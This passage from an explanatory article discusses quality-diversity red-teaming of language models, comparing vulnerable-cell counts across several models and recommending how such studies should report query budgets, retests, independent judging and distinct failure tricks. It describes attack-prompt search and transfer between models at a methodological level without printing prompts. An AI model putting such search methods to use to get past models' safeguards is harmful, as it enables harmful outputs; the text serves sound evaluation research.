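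Most of the evidence on newer models comes from outside researchers. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* took prompts written to attack Gemma-2-9B and tried them on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, where its prompts transferred better than those of the methods it was compared with. Munshi and colleagues found vulnerable cells in all five models they searched with a smaller budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, averaged 85 vulnerable cells over three runs, while the much older Claude Haiku 3.5 averaged 71.

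The difference of 14 cells between Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the older model is safer. Haiku 3.5's count had a standard deviation of about 37 cells between runs, compared with about one for Sonnet 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick's count varied even more, with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 84. A single run on such a model could make it look far safer or far weaker than it is on average.

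### What to report

Studies that compare archives should give every method the same number of queries to the target, counting those for candidates that never entered the archive, because extra queries alone could explain a lead like RainbowPlus's. If one method makes far more calls to its mutator or judge, the study should report those too.

Each prompt in the finished archive needs several new tests, because an elite may have won its cell with a single lucky response. Ten new responses per prompt would take only 1,000 queries for a 100-cell archive. Reporting the average success rate and the share of prompts that work at least half the time would be more informative than counting every prompt that produces any harmful response. The whole search also needs repeating, because retesting one archive doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

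A judge not used in the search should count the successes, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. The judge should assess both the harm and the cell labels, whereas the independent check in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* covered only the attack styles.

The most useful addition would be a count of distinct failures in each cell. A researcher could draw up to 20 working prompts from every cell, group those that rely on the same trick, and report the number of groups. Without the limit, a cell with 500 prompts would tend to yield more groups than one with 20. If 20 role-play prompts about fraud used two tricks and 20 slang prompts about hacking used nine, the developer would know that the hacking cell needs a broader fix, even though both cells have a success rate of 100%.
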